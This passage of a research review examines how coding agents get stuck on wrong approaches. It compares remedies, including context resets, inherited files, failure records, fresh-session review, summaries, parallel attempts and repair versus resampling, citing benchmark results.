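| Kept both and told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 14 |
| Replaced the call with a description | 16% | 8 |
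| Kept both and blocked the model from writing the same call | 8% | 10 |
| Deleted the attempt | 80% | 8 |

Deleting the failed attempt from the context made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. A repeat rate of 80% is close to the maximum of 83%, because an agent that fails at all six steps can repeat itself at only five of them. Deleting the failure restored the context that had produced it, and because the model ran at temperature zero, without random sampling, it made the same call again.

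Gumaan acknowledges that random sampling would change this result, but doesn't test it. Suppose the model gives the failed call a probability of 60% before the first attempt. If the harness deletes each failure and the model samples at random, three retries have a 78% chance of including at least one different call (1 − 0.6³). If the probability is 95%, the chance is only 14%. Sampling therefore helps much less when the model initially gives the wrong call a very high probability. The clean restarts in Shen and colleagues' experiment could succeed because the agent's attempts at the same bug varied.

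Less repetition didn't lead to more solved tasks. In one run where the harness blocked the failed call, the model wrote it again with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. The effect of the instruction not to repeat on repetition could be due to chance, but the agent solved four more tasks with it, which is less likely to be chance. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for this improvement.

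### Keeping the files

Jain and Vedam tested a context reset on four SymPy bugs with GPT-5.6 Luna. Normally, their harness ended a run when the model gave three replies in a row that weren't valid tool calls. In the test version, it cleared the conversation at that point and restarted the model with the original bug report, the edited files and a short list of the changed files. Both versions had a limit of 60 model calls.

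| | Normal harness | Context reset |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that solved the bug | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Runs that ended with invalid replies | 18 | 0 |
| Runs that reached the call limit | 1 | 20 |
| Average cost | $0.038 | $0.059 |

The reset stopped runs from ending in invalid replies, but agents then used up their remaining calls without fixing the bug, and costs rose by 57%. The edited files may have kept agents on a wrong approach, but the bugs may also have been too hard. Luna had solved them in only 1 of 40 earlier attempts, all starting from the original files, so the experiment was unlikely to show a benefit from any kind of reset. Invalid replies also don't reliably show that an agent's approach is wrong.

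A newer benchmark, *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives much better evidence about the files because it uses tasks that the agents can often solve. The researchers collected 198 cases in which an agent declared a task finished but its work failed hidden tests. They gave a second agent the original request and the files the first agent had left, without showing it the earlier conversation or telling it that the work had failed. They also ran the second agent on the same tasks from the original files.

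Most of the cases came from DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks. The last two columns of the table cover only the tests that the inherited work failed.

| Model | Tasks solved, clean start | Tasks solved, inherited work | Failing tests passed, clean start | Failing tests passed, inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | 66% | 34% | 84% | 48% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51% | 31% | 73% | 39% |
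| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72% | 20% | 88% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69% | 15% | 87% | 23% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 58% | 13% | 78% | 14% |

All five models did much worse with the inherited work, although half of the inherited states already passed at least 98.4% of the hidden tests. In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. The models could usually write code that passed those tests when they started from the original files.

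Agents always looked at the inherited changes but never discarded them and started again. In failed runs, they kept 86% to 99% of the lines the earlier agent had written. They also tended to work only where that agent had worked. When a file needed changes that the earlier agent hadn't made, agents edited it in 40% to 48% of runs from a clean start, but in only 7% to 15% of runs with inherited work, even though they often opened it.

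In one case, Gemini inherited an unfinished encryption package that failed 11 hidden tests, all of which Gemini had passed when it worked from a clean start. It read the changes, ran the package's own tests, which all passed, and submitted the work after 43 steps without editing any files.

Li and colleagues call this "acceptance bias". It differs somewhat from lock-in, because the agents had no failed test to explain away and may have thought the work was done. Most of them also took fewer steps than from a clean start. But the request contained the evidence they needed, since they had met its requirements when they started from the original files. GPT-6-Sol was more critical. In 11 of 30 failed runs the researchers examined, it identified the defect and tried unsuccessfully to repair it.

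The second agent hadn't written the faulty code or read any argument for it, so clearing a conversation evidently isn't enough when the files still contain the approach. But the benchmark includes only failed work, so it doesn't show that a harness should always discard the files. Discarding correct or nearly correct work would often make things worse. In Wang and colleagues' restarts, the new agent had to decide to use the old work, whereas the agents in *SWE-Residual* had to decide to remove it.

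### Keeping a record of what failed

An agent can avoid repeating failures by keeping a record of them instead of the whole conversation. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* with AIDE, a system that develops several versions of a machine-learning program in separate branches. Normally, only the agent repairing a crashed version sees the error, so other branches run into the same bug.

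The researchers added a shared list of bugs. After each crash, the harness recorded the error's type and cause, and later added any fix that worked. One entry named an option that the installed version of a software library no longer accepted, and the option that replaced it. Agents received the list before they wrote new code.

They tested the system with GPT-5-mini on nine prediction tasks, with ten two-hour runs for each. With the list, the share of program versions that hit a bug that had already occurred in the same run fell from 46% to 7.8%. The share that ran without an error rose from 55% to 79%, and all 90 runs produced a valid result, up from 73. The number of results that would have placed in the top 10% of human competitors rose from 22 to 38.

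The listed failures were only part of the reason for the improvement. The list also contained working fixes, and the researchers made the harness abandon any branch that timed out. Most of the bugs also reflected facts about the software, such as which options it accepts, and those facts hold whatever approach a branch takes. A record of failed repairs is harder to interpret because a repair can fail even when the diagnosis behind it is right.

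The entries quoted the failed code, which would probably have made Gumaan's models more likely to repeat it. GPT-5-mini is far more capable, and it usually had a working alternative next to the failed code. Either difference could explain why the list helped.

An agent can also get stuck when its record leaves out why something failed. In another experiment, Au and colleagues encouraged a second system, ML-Master, to tune its programs more thoroughly, which led it to write code that crashed. Its memory recorded the crash but not the cause, and the agent kept trying variants of the same broken approach.

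The clinic's agent could make the same mistake if its record listed only four failed cache fixes, because it might then try a fifth. A more useful entry would be "With the cache switched off, evening appointments still appear one day late." This keeps the evidence against the cache theory without repeating the argument for it. Wang and colleagues found that written summaries led new agents back into the same faulty reasoning, which is a reason to keep such entries close to what the tests showed.

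A list of failed solutions may not help. Jain and Vedam had Luna try each of their four bugs once more, starting from the original files, and gave it all the earlier failed patches, labelled as failures. None of the attempts succeeded, although one passed 99 of 100 relevant tests. This is only weak evidence against providing such a list, because each attempt had only 12 model calls and no earlier attempt at these bugs had succeeded that quickly.

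### Reviewing work in a new session

A reviewer needs the finished work but not the conversation that produced it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether leaving out the conversation improves a review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions.

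Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision (P, the share of reported problems that were planted errors) and recall (R, the share of planted errors that the review found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| What the reviewer could read | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session: finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session: whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
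| New session: finished work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session: whole conversation and a first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but not clearly better than a single same-session review. The first version of the paper reported a clear advantage over the single review too, but Song later found that this advantage came from one of three rounds of testing. Song also excluded one round of same-session reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results file.

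Even the clearer result could be due to a difference in language. The same-session reviews were in Korean, like the work itself, while the new-session reviews were in English. Claude may review better in English, but the English reviews may also have been at a disadvantage, because the scoring program compared their findings with Korean descriptions of the errors.

The planted errors may also make the test too easy for a same-session reviewer. An agent that makes its own mistake often leaves an argument for it in the conversation. A planted error probably has no such argument, so removing the conversation would help the reviewer less.

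The original request didn't improve the reviews in this experiment, but a reviewer can need it to find something the agent left out, as Claude did when looking for ignored requirements in Zhao and colleagues' logs. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, recommends giving a reviewer the code changes and the criteria for judging them, but not the reasoning behind them. It also warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. The reviewer should therefore report only problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

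### Whether a reset is like incubation

Song rejects the comparison between starting a new session and returning to a problem after a break. No time passes for a model between sessions, and it neither rests nor works on the problem unconsciously. Song argues that if incubation, the benefit of a break, explained the results, a delay within the same session should also help, and cites the poor second review as evidence that it doesn't. But there was no delay before that review, so it doesn't test the claim. A delay also wouldn't change what the model reads.

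The comparison between a reset and a human break works better if breaks help people mainly by letting them forget. Time would then matter only because it makes the wrong idea harder to recall. A reset immediately removes anything that was only in the context.

The forgetting account also predicts that a break helps most after a misleading start. Xiao and Yu's search experiment is a rough parallel. Earlier searches along a dead end hurt Qwen3-Next's performance far more than irrelevant searches did, so clearing a misleading history would help this model much more than clearing an irrelevant one. The difference was much smaller for most of the other models they tested.

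Inherited code may remind an agent of its old theory, just as the old photographs in Smith and Beda's experiment seemed to remind students of the wrong words. If the clinic's agent clears its conversation and then opens a file full of cache code, it may return to the same theory.

A reset removes more than ordinary forgetting does. The programmer who stops thinking about caches overnight still remembers that she tried them. After a reset, an agent remembers neither the idea nor its failure unless the harness keeps a record, so it can repeat the mistake. This happened when Gumaan deleted failed calls.

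Like a break, a reset leaves long-standing habits in place. An agent with such a habit gets a different first idea only if sampling happens to produce one or the context contains something new.

### Summaries and handoff notes

When the history grows too long, many harnesses have a language model replace it with a summary, a method called compaction. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenHands all do this.

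A summary can preserve the wrong approach while removing the evidence against it. If the clinic's agent summarises its work as "fixing stale cache entries; four fixes tried", the guess about the cache reads like a fact, and the two dates are gone. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that an agent can't detect such an error from the summary alone. Of the agents examined in *Inside the Scaffold*, only Gemini CLI checked its own summaries.

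*CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that a mostly accurate summary may also lead a model to assume it has all the information and not return to the documentation or code. The paper's method keeps exact excerpts from the agent's recent work instead of rewriting them. This avoids distorting the evidence, but it would also keep more of the wording that a model might copy.

Timing is also a problem. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that if a harness waits until the context is nearly full to summarise it, mistakes in the context may already have influenced many steps. If the harness summarises at fixed intervals, it may interrupt a piece of work and remove details the agent still needs.

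A harness can avoid choosing what to lose by storing the full history outside the context. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that records a series of coin tosses and later needs one specific result. A summary will eventually lose that result, but an agent with a tool for reading the stored history can look it up. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that does this with a permanent log, from which the harness can retrieve the events before a particular moment. The clinic's agent could then look up the exact test results, if it had a reason to, without rereading every argument about the cache.

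Anthropic has also used full resets between sessions, with a file that records the state of the work and the next steps for the next agent. In an account of building applications with long-running agents, Anthropic explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed these resets because it tended to finish too early as it approached what it believed was its context limit. Summaries alone didn't solve this. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the tendency, so the company dropped the resets. Because the resets addressed early stopping, dropping them doesn't show that newer models no longer get stuck on wrong approaches.

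The Claude Code guide deals with wrong approaches more directly. Anthropic advises users to clear the conversation after two failed corrections of the same problem and write a better prompt that includes what they have learned. Anthropic presents this advice as practical experience, not as an experimental result. The better prompt may matter as much as the clearing, because it gives the model something new to work from. When an agent runs without a user, it has to write that prompt itself, possibly while still relying on the wrong theory.

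Claude Code also saves a checkpoint at every prompt, from which a user can restore the conversation, the files or both. With the clinic's bug, restoring both to the point before the first cache edit would remove the argument and the code. The user could then tell Claude that evening appointments still appear one day late with the cache switched off. However, checkpoints cover only changes Claude made with its file-editing tools, so anything it changed by running a command would remain.

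## How forced alternatives work and what they cost

Clearing the context of the clinic's agent lets it form a new first idea, but that idea may well be the cache again. Forced alternatives rely less on chance because they make an agent produce or test several different approaches before it chooses one.

### Four procedures

Parallel attempts need the least preparation. A harness starts, say, five agents from the original files, stops them from reading each other's work, and collects five patches. The variety comes from random sampling, so the patches will differ in substance only if the model gives more than one diagnosis a reasonable probability. A test, a vote or a model acting as judge then picks one.

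A plan list requires the agent to write down several possible causes of the wrong dates before doing any work. It can see the causes it has already listed, so it can avoid repeating them. It then picks the most plausible cause or, if the harness requires it, runs a check on each. *OPE* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning. It argues that parallel lines of reasoning overlap, so each extra one adds little information, and it uses outlines to send them in different directions.

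In a tree or evolutionary search, the harness keeps several unfinished solutions at once. It has the model write a few programs, scores them, picks one for the model to change, adds the result to the collection and repeats the process. The branches differ because they start from different programs and the model's changes are partly random. The program with the best score wins, but the harness follows a selection rule that sometimes picks lower-scoring programs to change.

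An interruption works within a single attempt. At fixed intervals, or when the model seems uncertain, the harness inserts a sentence such as "Wait, we need to reconsider." The inserted sentence doesn't specify an alternative, and the model usually still has its earlier reasoning in the context. Often the later answer replaces the earlier one without a separate step to choose between them.

### Separate lines of reasoning

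Separate attempts are most useful if a bad beginning is hard to escape. Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, tested this with a small reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters) on 30 competition mathematics problems. They took attempts that had ended in a wrong answer, kept the first 100 to 1,600 tokens, and had the model continue from there 16 times. The longer the flawed beginning, the less often the model reached the right answer. Some of this decline is expected, because a longer extract is more likely to contain the decisive mistake, but the result still suggests that the model would do better to start again than to continue.

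Wen and colleagues then trained models to follow up to eight lines of reasoning at once. Each line starts with a special marker, and an attention mask keeps the model from seeing the other lines while it writes. Afterwards the model reads all the lines and writes a single answer. During training, the researchers assigned markers to example solutions at random, so no marker stands for a particular method, and much of the variety between lines probably still comes from random sampling.

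This table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems, with a limit of about 128,000 tokens per problem for every method:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One long line of reasoning | 49.8% | 68.9% |
| Eight lines, majority vote | 60.4% | 76.4% |
| Eight lines, merged by ParaThinker | 63.2% | 77.0% |

Most of the gain came from having eight attempts, since a simple vote did nearly as well as the trained merging method. But voting only works when a program can count matching answers, and patches to a clinic's website rarely match exactly.

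Attempts can share their first steps and branch later. *Parallel-R1* (2025) trains a model to open parallel lines of reasoning when it reaches a difficult step, summarise them and carry on. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), a model writes one line of reasoning first and then branches from selected points. This worked about as well as fully separate attempts and used 7% to 30% fewer tokens. Branching later often gave better results than branching early, so it isn't always best to discard the first steps.

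### What five attempts are worth

Extra attempts are worth less if they tend to fail together. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the attempts always fail together. With a correlation of 0.3, five attempts are worth 2.3 votes:

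5 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 2.3

At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of attempts is worth only 3.3 votes (1/ρ).

If a reliable test can recognise the right fix, what matters is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose each of five agents has a 40% chance of finding the clinic's time-zone error. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 92%:

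1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.922

Now suppose that 30% of the time all five start with the same idea and succeed or fail together, which again gives a correlation of 0.3. The chance falls to 77%:

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.922 ≈ 0.77

That is slightly worse than three independent attempts.

Real correlations can be higher. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings. Using different models helped somewhat. Nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), and ten were worth 3.5 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). The models in these studies judged answers rather than solving problems, so the figures may not apply to a coding agent's attempts.

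It isn't clear which models are different enough to combine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small models made rough numerical estimates, their errors were not clearly more alike within a model family than across families. The average errors of any two models had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of outliers.

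Assigning different methods may not help either. *Model Capability Dominates* examines telling each voter to use a different strategy on competition mathematics, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. It describes the idea as intuitive but wrong, and concludes that the model's ability matters far more. This is only indirect evidence against plan lists, because a list of possible causes for a bug is more specific than a list of general strategies.

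### Choosing between the alternatives

Even when one attempt is right, selection can pick a wrong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of that agreement is inevitable with only a few options, but the paper attributes much of it to shared misconceptions.

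A vote favours the answer that occurs to most models first. If four of the clinic's five agents blame the cache, the vote will reject the fifth agent's correct diagnosis. Replacing the vote with a panel of AI judges may not solve this, because judges can share the same mistake. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel on all three datasets. A test that checks the displayed dates would accept the fifth agent's patch even if its diagnosis was unusual.

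### Repairing a program or writing a new one

When a test is available, a harness can use its next attempt to repair the last program or to write a new one. In a repair, the model can use the error message, but it also reads the failed program. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) compared the two approaches on the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval, allowing five attempts per problem.

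| Model | Solved by repair | Solved by new samples | Tokens for repair | Tokens for new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair becomes more competitive as models become more capable. The evidence is thin because the differences are only four to six problems, and rerunning Llama 3.3 70B with the same repair prompt changed the number it had solved after two repairs by five. The repairs also ran at temperature zero and the new samples at 0.8, so the error message wasn't the only difference between them.

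The token counts make repair look more efficient than it is. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while sampling apparently drew five programs for every problem, even after one had passed. Llama 3.3 70B made 236 attempts with repair, at about 475 tokens each, and 820 with sampling, at about 280 tokens each. If sampling had also stopped at the first success, it would probably have used fewer tokens than repair.

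The kind of error made a larger difference. Across seven models, repair fixed about 77% of programs that had used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran normally and gave the wrong result. The clinic's failed test is of the second kind, since it shows a wrong date but not where the date went wrong. At least three-quarters of the gains came in the first two rounds of repair, which is a reason to consider a new sample after that.

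A harness can also decide between the two at every step. In 2024, Tang, Hu and colleagues, in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, described the choice as one between exploiting a program that already passes many tests and exploring one that has received less attention. Their method, REx, works as follows:

1. For each program, the harness records h, the share of tests it passes, and N, the number of times the model has failed to repair it.
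2. It draws a random number for each program from the distribution Beta(1 + Ch, 1 + C(1 − h) + N), where the constant C sets how much the test results count.
3. It shows the model the program with the highest number, along with a test that the program fails, and asks for a repair. An empty program is always among the candidates, and choosing it means starting afresh.
4. It adds the new program to the collection and returns to step 1.

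The average draw for a program is (1 + Ch) / (2 + C + N), where h is the fraction of tests it passes, N is the number of failed repairs, and C is a constant. With C = 10, a program that passes 80% of its tests starts with an average of 0.75. After four failed repairs, its average falls to 0.56, below the 0.58 of a program that passes 60% and has had no repair attempts. Because the draws are random, either program could still be chosen next.

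With GPT-4, REx typically needed 1.5 to 5 times fewer model calls than simpler search rules on programming, visual puzzles and software verification. It ended up solving only modestly more problems, and it was no faster on easy programming problems.

REx could still keep following the cache theory, because it counts failures per program, not per idea. Each new cache fix would enter the collection as a new program with no failed repairs. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) points out that REx and two newer search methods choose branches using only scores and counts. The paper's own method also uses the content of a proposed edit. This might help a search detect when new code repeats an earlier idea, although the method is designed to find repairs efficiently.

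Research agents have the same difficulty keeping branches useful. MLEvolve changed direction many times in the Kaggle competitions, but these changes brought no overall gain.

### Asking a model to reconsider

Models sometimes change direction without being told to. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked for such changes in over a million pieces of written reasoning, mostly by a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. It counted a change only if the text contained a phrase such as "wait" and GPT-4o judged that the plan had changed. About 6.3% of the pieces met both conditions.

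On mathematics problems, the small Qwen model was right 14% of the time when it changed direction and 33% of the time when it didn't. Part of this gap arises because models change direction more often on hard problems, which they are also more likely to get wrong. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduces the gap from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing direction caused the errors, because a model has more reason to change direction when an attempt is already going badly.

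The researchers then had the model answer again with an added sentence telling it to reconsider, and its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers but made 23,500 right ones wrong. A larger Qwen model gained 6.0 points, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.2. On cryptic crosswords, the small Qwen model gained only half a point.

The 8.4-point gain came from asking the model to reconsider every time, whether or not it was uncertain. A smaller experiment tested whether uncertainty, measured by how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens, predicted when asking would help. When uncertainty was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct second answer were 2.2 to 2.5 times as high, after controlling for the problem and whether the first answer was right. A harness could therefore ask only uncertain models to reconsider,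 which would leave more right answers alone. But it would miss an agent that is confident about a wrong theory, as the clinic's agent may be.

The improvement also doesn't show that the model found a different approach. It may have kept the same method and corrected its arithmetic.

### Changing the subject

An unrelated interruption is closer to what people do during a break. *Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026) tested such interruptions on base models, which have only learned to continue text. Each model wrote 4,500 tokens from an opening sentence, with no task to solve. In the main condition, a program inserted a change of subject, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," every 150 tokens.

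Claude Opus 5 rated how surprising the text after each interruption point was on a scale from 0 to 10. With a penalty on repeated words in both conditions, the average was 1.6 without interruptions and 3.0 with them. A blank paragraph break made no difference, so the gain came from the new subject. The program rotated through four sentences, and the model often copied what it had written the last time the same sentence appeared, which inflated the gain. Excluding the copied passages reduced it from 1.4 points to 1.2. The stories as a whole did not improve, and Claude rated those interrupted every 150 tokens as less surprising than the uninterrupted ones.

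These ratings measure novelty, not whether an idea solves a problem. In October, Ono Filho revised the August paper and added a task that a program could check: writing rules for packing items into as few bins as possible. Interrupting the model every 300 tokens to suggest a "new angle" raised the number of different working rules per run from 1.8 to 5.1, but the best rule was no better. Also clearing the context at each interruption raised the number to 6.6, and the best rules were slightly better than without interruptions.

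### Too little time for each idea

More alternatives also mean more computation or less work on each one. With a total of 8,000 tokens, ParaThinker's smaller model solved 7.9% of one set of competition problems using eight lines of reasoning, while the original model solved 23.5% using one. With 128,000 tokens, they solved 48.1% and 27.4%. Running the lines at the same time can shorten the wait, and 16 lines took less than twice as long as one on a single graphics processor. But the model still had to write all 16, and coding agents also need separate copies of the files and separate test runs.

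A model can also leave a good idea before developing it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call this "underthinking". They report that over 70% of wrong answers by early reasoning models, including QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, contained at least one line of thought that could have led to the right answer.

That share is probably too high. Two other models were given the correct answer and judged each line of thought, and in a check of this method they wrongly approved about 18% of the bad ones. If these errors were independent, an answer with ten bad lines of thought would have an 87% chance of at least one wrong approval (1 − 0.818¹⁰).

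Wang and colleagues got better evidence by also making switching harder. During the first 600 tokens of each line of thought, they lowered the scores of words such as "alternatively", which cut the odds of each by a factor of about 20. QwQ's accuracy on 30 competition problems rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, and an instruction to finish every idea lowered it to 72.4%.

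*SmartSwitch* (2025) also found that premature switching was more common on harder problems and in wrong answers. Difficulty could cause both the switching and the wrong answers, but the experiment with the penalty suggests that switching itself does some harm. A harness that interrupts on a fixed schedule risks the same harm, which resembles the way agents sometimes overwrite a nearly correct patch. Testing each idea before starting the next would reduce that risk.

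### How this compares with parallel prototyping

In the parallel prototyping experiment, designers did better when they made several advertisements before receiving criticism. Agents can keep their attempts more strictly separate than people can, because attempts made in separate contexts can't influence one another. An agent can also compare the finished attempts, as ParaThinker does when it reads all its lines of reasoning.

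Unlike the designers' two schedules, the agent experiments don't isolate the order of work and feedback. In Arimbur's comparison, repairs came with error messages but new samples didn't. A closer comparison would give an agent five test results in each condition. In one condition, the agent would see the result of each fix before writing the next. In the other, it would write three fixes before seeing any results, then two more before seeing the rest.

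Such a test could also show whether delaying the results makes an agent's fixes more varied, as it did with the designers' prototypes. It would need to include agents that are already stuck, because most of the models here, like the designers, weren't stuck when they started. These results therefore don't show whether forced alternatives would free an agent that has already spent forty steps on a cache.
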